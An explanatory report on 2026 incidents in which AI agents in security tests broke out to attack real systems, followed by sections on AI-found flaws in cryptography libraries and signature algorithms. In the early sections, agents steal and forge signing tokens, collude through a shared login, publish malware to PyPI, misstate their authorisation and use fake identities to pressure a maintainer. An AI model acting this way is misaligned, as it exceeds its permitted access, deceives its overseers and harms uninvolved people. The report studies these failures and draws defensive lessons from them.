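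The first statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face seemed to describe different attacks. OpenAI cited stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's later report includes both accounts.

### Forged tokens at both companies

The agents also obtained signing keys. At Hugging Face, they took the company's token-signing material, and one agent used it to forge a token to download a private file from a user's account. At OpenAI, agents took the package service's key for signing administrator tokens, and the service accepted a token they forged with it. These keys gave access to far less than the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 used in 2023, but the forgeries worked the same way.

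The theft at OpenAI took place on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found the key in files the earlier agents had left in storage that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in. They used it to sign a new administrator token, which the service also accepted. OpenAI notes that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the service, because they could make a new credential whenever they wanted one. Deleting their accounts would not have removed them while the key still worked.

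NIST and CISA recommend replacing keys every 90 days for the most sensitive systems, but a key on that schedule would probably still have been valid after six days. If an agent might use a stolen key within days, or leave it where others can find it, the owner has to replace the key as soon as there is reason to suspect a theft.

Earlier, in late June, agents had become administrators of the same package service without a stolen signing key. The service should have refused a token with an invalid signature, but it exchanged the token for a valid one with administrator rights. The condition that failed was the correctness of the checking software, as in the Microsoft Entra flaw that Mollema discovered. OpenAI blocked the faulty function on 5 and 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through another flaw.

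OpenAI had made matters worse by giving many of its test environments the same login for the package service. The agents used this login to leave messages for each other and as their starting point for becoming administrators. A shared login makes it harder to work out who did what, and cancelling it cuts off everyone at once. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tests in July.

In a separate attempt, agents got the package service to store their own software under the name of a trusted program. A computer that requested the program by name would have received the agents' software, but checking its hash against a known value would have led the computer to reject it. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test ran the software.

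### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, using a language model that sorts its security alerts. It reported the case to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The investigators then switched to a model on the company's own servers, which also kept the credentials in those records in-house.

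On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity connected with the package service. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its investigation had shown they were taken, so both companies realised they might be dealing with the same intrusion.

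OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the employees on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, investigators found an unauthorised administrator account on the service. They took the service offline, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were.

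When OpenAI did act, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The Decoder adds that the agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, though OpenAI describes this access as limited. The most notable case involved one user's account at an unnamed company, whose login had also been exposed on the internet.

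For several days, Hugging Face was investigating a crime while OpenAI did not know that its own test had caused it. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, later said OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record. Hugging Face could not have learned this from the credentials, because a valid token contains no information about its user's motives.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs. In September it added a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

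In each case the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not need to find an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

| Model | What gave way | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | A password stored in a file | Administrator access and one person's data |
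| Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic weaknesses in a company's web application | A database of real users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An unclaimed package name, then credentials exposed by a scanner | A security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Credentials on an exposed page, access tokens and passwords | Outside servers and cloud accounts |

Most of these incidents involved ordinary security failures, where a system either protected a credential poorly or didn't require one. Anthropic says the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and didn't exploit complex flaws. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the same pattern in the fourth, where the early version of Opus 4.6 used the password it had found to collect more credentials. The model had accidentally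 made its assigned target unreachable and had tried to give up, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million records that an automatic filter selected, and an earlier automated search had missed an incident.

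### A package name that anyone could claim

The Mythos 5 incident began with a malicious Python package, not a stolen credential. A document in the exercise told a fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The model opened a PyPI account and published malware under the missing package's name. The malware ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

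Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. There is no sign that ordinary developers installed the package, so the incident is less alarming than the number first made it seem. But one of the scanners exposed its owner's credentials while running the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Machines used to run suspicious programs should not hold valuable credentials.

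Trusted publishing would not have prevented this, because the model owned the package. The weak point was assuming that a package with the expected name came from the expected publisher, although nobody had claimed the name before the model did.

Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about a name. In four separate runs, it attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers paused the record of one run and asked the model whether it was authorised to enter the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

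The researchers also reran the model from the point where it discovered the company. When they changed nothing, it acted against the real system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the business was genuine and years old made almost no difference, with the figure at 67%. Telling the model that access was not permitted had a much larger effect. A notice on the company's system reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the system. An explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

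### Genuine certificates mistaken for a simulation

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections. It also took the date on the machines, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged.

A browser would have checked the chain of signatures, but the model apparently relied on what it had learned in training, which goes out of date as CAs introduce new keys and names.

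Anthropic's unreleased research model made a better check by comparing the fingerprint of a CA's certificate, which is a hash of its contents, with the publicly known value. They matched. A certificate chain that leads to a genuine root is strong evidence of a real website, because the builders of a simulation can copy a CA's certificate but can't use its private key to sign new ones. The model noted the match but still decided that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns.

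Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had been unable to tell from the evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of them.

They then reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real, such as certificate details. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of cases with or without the new evidence. An explicit statement that the server was on the live public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

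These percentages come from edited records, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Even so, the difference between what the model said and what it did is large enough to matter. An agent can use a certificate to check which site it has reached, but nothing in the certificate makes the agent act on the result.

Anthropic changed its interpretation as a result. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as people intend. In September it wrote that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

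### The maintainer who refused

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, which it deliberately allowed to use the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

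The help desks that reset accounts at the Co-op and Transport for London had to decide who was calling, but the maintainer could examine the code itself, so it mattered less who had sent it or how many others seemed to support it. This is a good argument for having reviewers read what they approve, but it is a single case. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

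AISI noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving one of its test machines through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier.

### Old weaknesses or a new kind of threat?

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. McKerchar sees no difference in technique between an agent and a human intruder: "The controls that stop one stop the other." On this view, organisations should do what they already ought to be doing, including limiting what intruders can reach and guarding credentials, which are as useful to an agent as to a person.

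OpenAI agrees that strong authentication, isolation and narrow permissions remain essential, but says agents change the threat because they can work without continuous human direction, persist for a very long time and build on each other's discoveries. It calls the July incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

The records support much of this. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face tokens posted them where other agents could see them, and agents in separate tests later used a stolen production credential that they had not found themselves. Each leak could therefore help every agent that read the messages. The agents also kept going when their tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

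OpenAI also predicts that criminals will adopt such groups of agents and that their attacks will be more sophisticated. This is plausible, since criminals have no reason to keep the safeguards that testers switch off, but the July incident does not show it happening. Both sides also have an interest in their interpretation. Sophos sells many of the protections that McKerchar recommends, and OpenAI looks better if the cause was a new kind of threat than if it was a shared login and an alert that its staff did not act on.

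Anthropic's four incidents fit McKerchar's view well. Each involved one agent working alone, and better passwords and fewer open services would have stopped much of what the agents did. The Hugging Face case fits less well because the agents found several previously unknown flaws, which no organisation can fix in advance. But they also relied on exposed tokens, a shared login and a key left in readable storage.

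McKerchar seems right about what needs fixing, and OpenAI seems right that there is little time to fix it. Owners of leaked secrets often leave them working for years. That is much more dangerous when agents can search for tokens, test them and share the ones that work than when a thief has to find and try each one by hand. A weekend was long enough for the agents at Hugging Face, which has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an employee within minutes on any day.

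It is less clear how often agents in everyday use would behave like this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which would still be an alarming rate for an agent with real credentials.

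The agents in these reports used valid credentials, copied signing keys or found software that failed to check what it received. None of the reports describes an agent breaking into a certificate authority or defeating a signature algorithm. This is only weak evidence that the authorities and algorithms would withstand a determined attack, because the exercises did not require one and the agents had easier methods available.

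## How many flaws does AI find in the software that checks signatures?

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal service because the service accepted a token with an invalid signature. The flaw was in the program that checked the token, and the signature algorithm itself was sound. Such mistakes are even easier to make when checking a certificate, because the program also has to read a complicated file format and reject the certificate whenever an error occurs.

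Few programmers write this code themselves. Most use a shared library, which is ready-made code that many programs include. The best known is OpenSSL, which more than 95% of IT organisations use, according to the security company AISLE (2026). Another library, wolfSSL, is common in routers and industrial equipment and is used in about 5 billion devices and apps, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. One mistake in a library can therefore expose a huge number of products to the same forgery.

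### Audits of OpenSSL, Amazon's libraries and CIRCL

AISLE began searching OpenSSL with its own AI system in August 2025. The system found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in its release of 27 January 2026, including some that dated back to 1998. OpenSSL adopted AISLE's suggested fixes for five of them. The system also caught six other bugs before they reached a release.

Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, rated one of the 12 flaws High, one Moderate and ten Low. Only two directly concerned authentication. Both could leave part of the data unprotected by the signature or authentication code, so someone could change that part unnoticed, though only in unusual uses of the library. The other ten were crashes and memory errors, but some of these also matter for authentication. The High flaw might have let an attacker without any key run code on the victim's machine,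 and whoever controls a machine can skip its signature checks. In February OpenSSL extended its description of the High flaw after another engineer, Jan Lübbe, reported that it affected a second type of message.

In April OpenSSL (2026) fixed seven flaws and credited AISLE's researchers on five, all crashes or memory errors rated Low. Other people had reported two of the five first. An engineer at Red Hat reported the only flaw with a higher rating, a possible data leak. In its own announcement, AISLE gave one flaw a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, but OpenSSL rates it Low because at worst it can crash a program under rare conditions.

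AISLE then searched two of Amazon's libraries, AWS-LC and s2n-tls. *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* (Rogers) describes 13 issues. Amazon published advisories for three and fixed the other ten as ordinary bugs. Two of the 13 concern authentication. One let a library accept some signed messages without properly checking every signer's certificate, and the other leaked timing information about an authentication code. Amazon says the flaws did not affect its cloud services.

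zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* covers seven flaws in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of newer methods. Four of them could have let a program accept something false or skip a required check.

| Audit | Flaws | Bear directly on authentication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenSSL, April 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| Amazon's AWS-LC and s2n-tls | 13 | 2 |
| Cloudflare's CIRCL | 7 | 4 |

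That makes 8 of 37, but four of the eight are in an experimental library. In the OpenSSL and Amazon audits, the figure is 4 of 30, or about 13%.

### Why severity ratings disagree

zkSecurity published the AI's rating of each CIRCL flaw next to Cloudflare's.

| Type of flaw | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shares of a signing key | Critical | Low |
| Forged proof accepted | High | Low |
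| Forged combined signature accepted | Medium | High |
| Forged proof accepted, from another cause | High | Low |
| Missing check for a shared key | Medium | Medium |
| Wrong result when combining signatures | High | Medium |
| Access rules bypassed in encrypted files | Critical | Critical |

The AI overrated four flaws, underrated one and agreed with Cloudflare on two. The one it underrated was a well-known way to forge signatures. The AI recognised the attack but reasoned that programs using the library were supposed to prevent it.

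Cloudflare assigned its ratings under its own bounty programme, which considers whether a flaw affects Cloudflare's services, so they are not a neutral standard either. A forged proof may be harmless to Cloudflare but serious for another company that uses the same library. Neither the AI nor Cloudflare can examine all of those other uses.

The same gap appears in a much larger set of flaws that Anthropic's Claude models found in open-source software of all kinds. In April, outside experts hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports on a later, larger sample of 1,752 findings rated high or critical, of which reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle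 In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers may prefer to play down their own mistakes, but they also know best which code an attacker can reach.

Finding all 12 flaws in a release is therefore good evidence that AI can search old, heavily reviewed code, but weak evidence of how many forgeries would have worked. Counts of unchecked findings are even weaker evidence. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 projects and got over a thousand candidate flaws, and its biggest bottleneck is now having experts check them.

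### Forged certificates in wolfSSL

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, has found flaws that bear more directly on authentication. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports programming mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. The model also helped find separate weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which are described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

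Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its models' findings (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 November it listed 12 flaws in the wolfSSL library with CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. Anthropic classed five of them as failures to check a certificate or the authenticity of data. The worst would have let someone forge a certificate for any website. The ledger also includes a complete bypass of certificate checks in another library, Botan.

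An attacker can use such a flaw to make a device accept forged certificates, as DigiNotar's intruder could, but without breaking into a certificate authority (CA). Only a corrected library removes the problem. The measures that limit the damage from a dishonest or careless CA don't help much, because no CA issued the forged certificate, so there is nothing for one to log or revoke, and the forger can choose the expiry date.

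wolfSSL says it already spent thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, and that none of them had found what Mythos did. AISLE draws the opposite lesson from OpenSSL's April release, where it had five findings and Anthropic one: it argues that a well-designed system of several models beats a single powerful one. Each company is generalising from one library, and neither comparison controls for how hard the others had looked.

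### What a mathematical proof leaves out

If AI can keep finding mistakes that reviewers and tests have missed, the obvious answer is to prove that the code has none. In formal verification, programmers write a precise specification of what the code should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input.

Cryspen develops its cryptography library, libcrux, partly in this way. Symbolic Software audited Cryspen's code in early 2026. Its paper *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) counts 16 bugs in six projects and does not credit AI with finding them. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* places nine of an earlier group of 13 bugs in unverified code and the other four in verified code.

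One of the bugs that the proofs didn't cover made a program reject about 75% of valid signatures of a common type. Each of these signatures contains two large numbers, and the program rejected the signature if either number's leading bit was 1. Each leading bit is 0 about half the time, so only about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of signatures passed. A proof about one part of a program also doesn't rule out missing checks elsewhere. Another program, Bertie, had been the subject of formal verification research, but it accepted a website's certificate without checking who had issued it or which site it named.

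Bugs inside the verified part are a harder problem because a proof that starts from a false assumption can reach a false conclusion even if every step is valid. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) identifies a wrong specification behind the proofs for one type of processor in the code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method. Symbolic Software also found that Cryspen's build system did not check the proofs by default.

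Cryspen disputed some of this, writing in February that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", according to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that not all of libcrux is verified yet, that each part documents what the company has proved, and that the code relies on unverified compiler functions. The two companies also disagreed about how to report the bugs. Symbolic Software says Cryspen rejected its fixes, blocked its account and later used the fixes without credit, while Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible. Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan has since conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories".

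Cryspen's defence depends on what counts as verified code. Code can match its specification and still be wrong if the specification is wrong. Proofs are still worth having because they can rule out memory errors and crashes in the code they cover, and these made up most of the OpenSSL flaws. But a company choosing a verified library needs to know which functions the proofs cover, what they assume and whether anyone checked them against the version it is installing.

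### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage in the short term, but they expect defenders to gain more in the long run because developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. They compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers also worried people at first and are now a standard part of testing.

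Defenders may have little time to fix a flaw before attackers find it. In June, OpenSSL (2026) fixed a flaw that could make programs accept forged messages, 89 days after an independent researcher first reported it on 12 March. Anthropic also reported it on 17 April, as did two more people in late May. Six separate parties reported one of April's flaws within 45 days. An attacker with similar tools could have found the same flaws in the same weeks without reporting them.

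*OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* from stack.watch counts 68 flaws in OpenSSL so far in 2026, up from 18 in 2025. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists eight flaws from November, all rated Low. This may mean that serious flaws are getting harder to find, although most of January's were also rated Low.

Repairs are not keeping up with reports, at least in open-source software as a whole. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports will turn out to be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Patches also take time,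 and maintainers are clearly short of it. longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some had asked it to slow down.

wolfSSL can usually repair its own code quickly, in 36 hours on average. The manufacturer of a router then has to build the new version into its firmware, and the owner has to install it. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix and advises owners to keep them off the internet.

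For those devices, publishing a fix can increase the risk of attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to write working attacks for 40 Linux flaws that developers had already fixed, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One attack took half a day to write and cost less than $1,000. Owners who install updates once a year can no longer count on attackers needing months to study each fix.

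There is little evidence so far that anyone has used these library flaws in an attack. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194* found no public attack code and no confirmed use of the wolfSSL forgery flaw when wolfSSL disclosed it, and OpenSSL's advisories from January, April and June mention no attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because a device that wrongly accepts a forged certificate treats the connection as normal, and its owner may see nothing to report.

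Defenders probably already gain more than attackers in browsers and cloud services, whose makers can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the new version themselves. Attackers gain more in routers, industrial controllers and other equipment that nobody updates, and they will keep that advantage until the owners replace or disconnect it.

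## Has AI weakened the mathematics behind digital signatures?

Updating wolfSSL can fix a mistake in its code, but a weakness in a signature algorithm affects every program that uses the algorithm. In July 2026 Anthropic showed that an AI model could find such a weakness in a signature algorithm not yet in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They did not name the methods, so the public doesn't know whether ordinary website and software signatures are affected.

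### The problems that signatures depend on

Every signature method depends on a problem that is easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve. For RSA, the problem is finding the two primes that were multiplied to produce a large number.

Elliptic-curve signatures, which are smaller and common on websites, depend on a different problem. In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, the owner raises 3 to a secret power, divides the result by 17 and publishes the remainder. If the remainder is 13, an outsider can try one power after another and soon find that the secret is 4, since 3^4 = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. The real methods combine points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers, and the secret can have 78 digits. For P-256, the most common curve, the best published attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps.

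A large quantum computer could solve both problems. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, therefore uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its underlying problem is like solving a set of equations with hundreds of unknowns in which every answer is slightly wrong. Ordinary algebra would work if the answers were exact, but the small errors grow with each step until the result is useless. ML-DSA's lattices also have a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short but which an attacker might be able to exploit. A second standard, SLH-DSA, depends only on hash functions and produces much larger signatures.

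Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried for years to solve them and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into those attempts, and AI can now add a great deal of effort in a short time.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a lattice signature method that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. Its main attraction was its small signatures. The smallest version intended for real use produces 555-byte signatures, less than a quarter the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature.

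Experts had reviewed the signature scheme HAWK for two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Anthropic estimates that recovering a private key at the smallest size, HAWK-256, takes 2^38 steps, down from an earlier estimate of 2^64, which makes the attack about 67 million times faster. Anthropic's code recovers such a key in a few hours, while the same computer would have needed more than ten thousand years at the old estimate.

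The result had no effect on deployed systems because HAWK was still a candidate. Its designers had provided HAWK-256 as a target for researchers, and the larger sizes remain impractical to attack. The weakness is specific to HAWK and does not affect ML-DSA. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore the intended security but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

Mythos combined mathematical tools that specialists already knew and applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. The researcher who guided it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Other methods may well have similar weaknesses that no specialist has had time to look for. But NIST holds these competitions to find weak candidates before anyone relies on them. Researchers broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

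Mythos also made an attack on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack has no practical use, because it works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling and would still require 2^105 messages encrypted with the victim's key. AES does not make signatures, but its design may explain why it held up better than HAWK. Designers deliberately make ciphers and hash functions messy, whereas a public-key method needs an orderly structure that lets the owner do something an outsider can't. That structure gives AI more to exploit, which is a reason to expect SLH-DSA to hold up better than the lattice methods.

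People may struggle to check such results as fast as AI produces them. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack requires too much computation to run. Mythos developed the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers were concerned about what further advances might bring. On 16 November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new results on lattices. Rumours spread over the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

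Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. Three support the security of lattice methods. The fourth describes how a quantum computer could attack the kind of structured lattice used in ML-DSA and in ML-KEM, the related standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

The most detailed outside review is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. CIRG found that breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA with the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach, so the new one gives an attacker no advantage at the key sizes in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

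Cryptographers care about the paper because the number of steps in its attack grows relatively slowly. Suppose an ordinary attack takes 2^n steps, where n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. For the new attack, the number grows roughly like n^(c × log n), where the logarithm is in base 2 and c is a constant. If c were 16, a value chosen only for illustration, the new attack would take 2^1024 steps at n = 256 and 2^1296 at n = 512. It would therefore need far more steps than the ordinary attack at these sizes, but fewer once n was large enough. ML-DSA doesn't reach those sizes, because its stronger versions add more parts and keep n at 256.

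CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions a separate group of attacks on structured lattices that would run on ordinary computers and build on a result from OpenAI. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, and CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need in practice. With two lines of progress against the same structure, making ML-DSA the only replacement for today's signatures would be unwise.

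Even so, CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break RSA or elliptic curves than to carry out the new attack.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made a separate announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

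The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, separately told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition the same day.

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the NSA referred to several companies and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The same day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked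 modern encryption.

The joint statement of 5 December settled part of the question. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms are weak, how much work an attack would take, whether it needs a quantum computer or exactly when they made the discoveries. The remedy is to adopt post-quantum methods, so the weaknesses are probably in the public-key methods they would replace, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. An attack that recovers private keys from public ones would threaten encryption as well as signatures, because these methods are used for both.

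*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects statements from others who have tried to narrow this down. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

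None of this establishes that P-256 has a practical weakness. The NSA told its audience to find and remove several methods common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, but it would have had reason to do so anyway, since it doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe these methods as broken. The guidance also suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if the NSA thought RSA of that size was about to fail.

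The companies' own behaviour may be better evidence. They know what they found, and they have moved the date by which they plan to finish their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They may also want to set an example, but the change is expensive, so it suggests that they consider the risk serious within a year or so.

Which signing keys would be at risk depends on the missing estimate of how much computation an attack needs. If recovering one key took months on a large cluster of computers, an attacker would gain little from a website key that its owner replaces every few weeks, and would instead target a root key, a software publisher's key or a key that signs login tokens. If recovery took minutes, almost nothing that uses the algorithm would be safe. In either case, a hardware security module (HSM) would not help, because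 the attacker would calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device. Transparency logs would be of limited help because they also sign with ordinary keys, and an attacker who recovered those could forge evidence that a certificate was in a log.

### Should the companies publish what they found?

Secrecy protects people who can't change their systems quickly, because criminals could use a published attack at once. Even a partial description might soon lead to a working attack, since Mythos could turn Linux fixes into working attacks. The general remedy is also already known. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop such attacks.

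Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, argues that the lack of reliable information is itself harmful. People who don't know what is broken may try to replace everything at once, and a rushed upgrade can cost more and take important systems offline. The NSA may also have known about the weaknesses before the companies did and kept them for its own use, but only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST as the government's main voice.

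Secrecy also works only until someone else makes the same discovery. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford. Two companies have now separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer cited in the joint statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

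The US government may nevertheless restrict that research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI work on cryptography. The NSA has reportedly proposed that researchers on any future work hold security clearances and show the agency their findings first. Such rules might reduce leaks, but they would leave decisions about disclosure to an agency that benefits from breaking codes.

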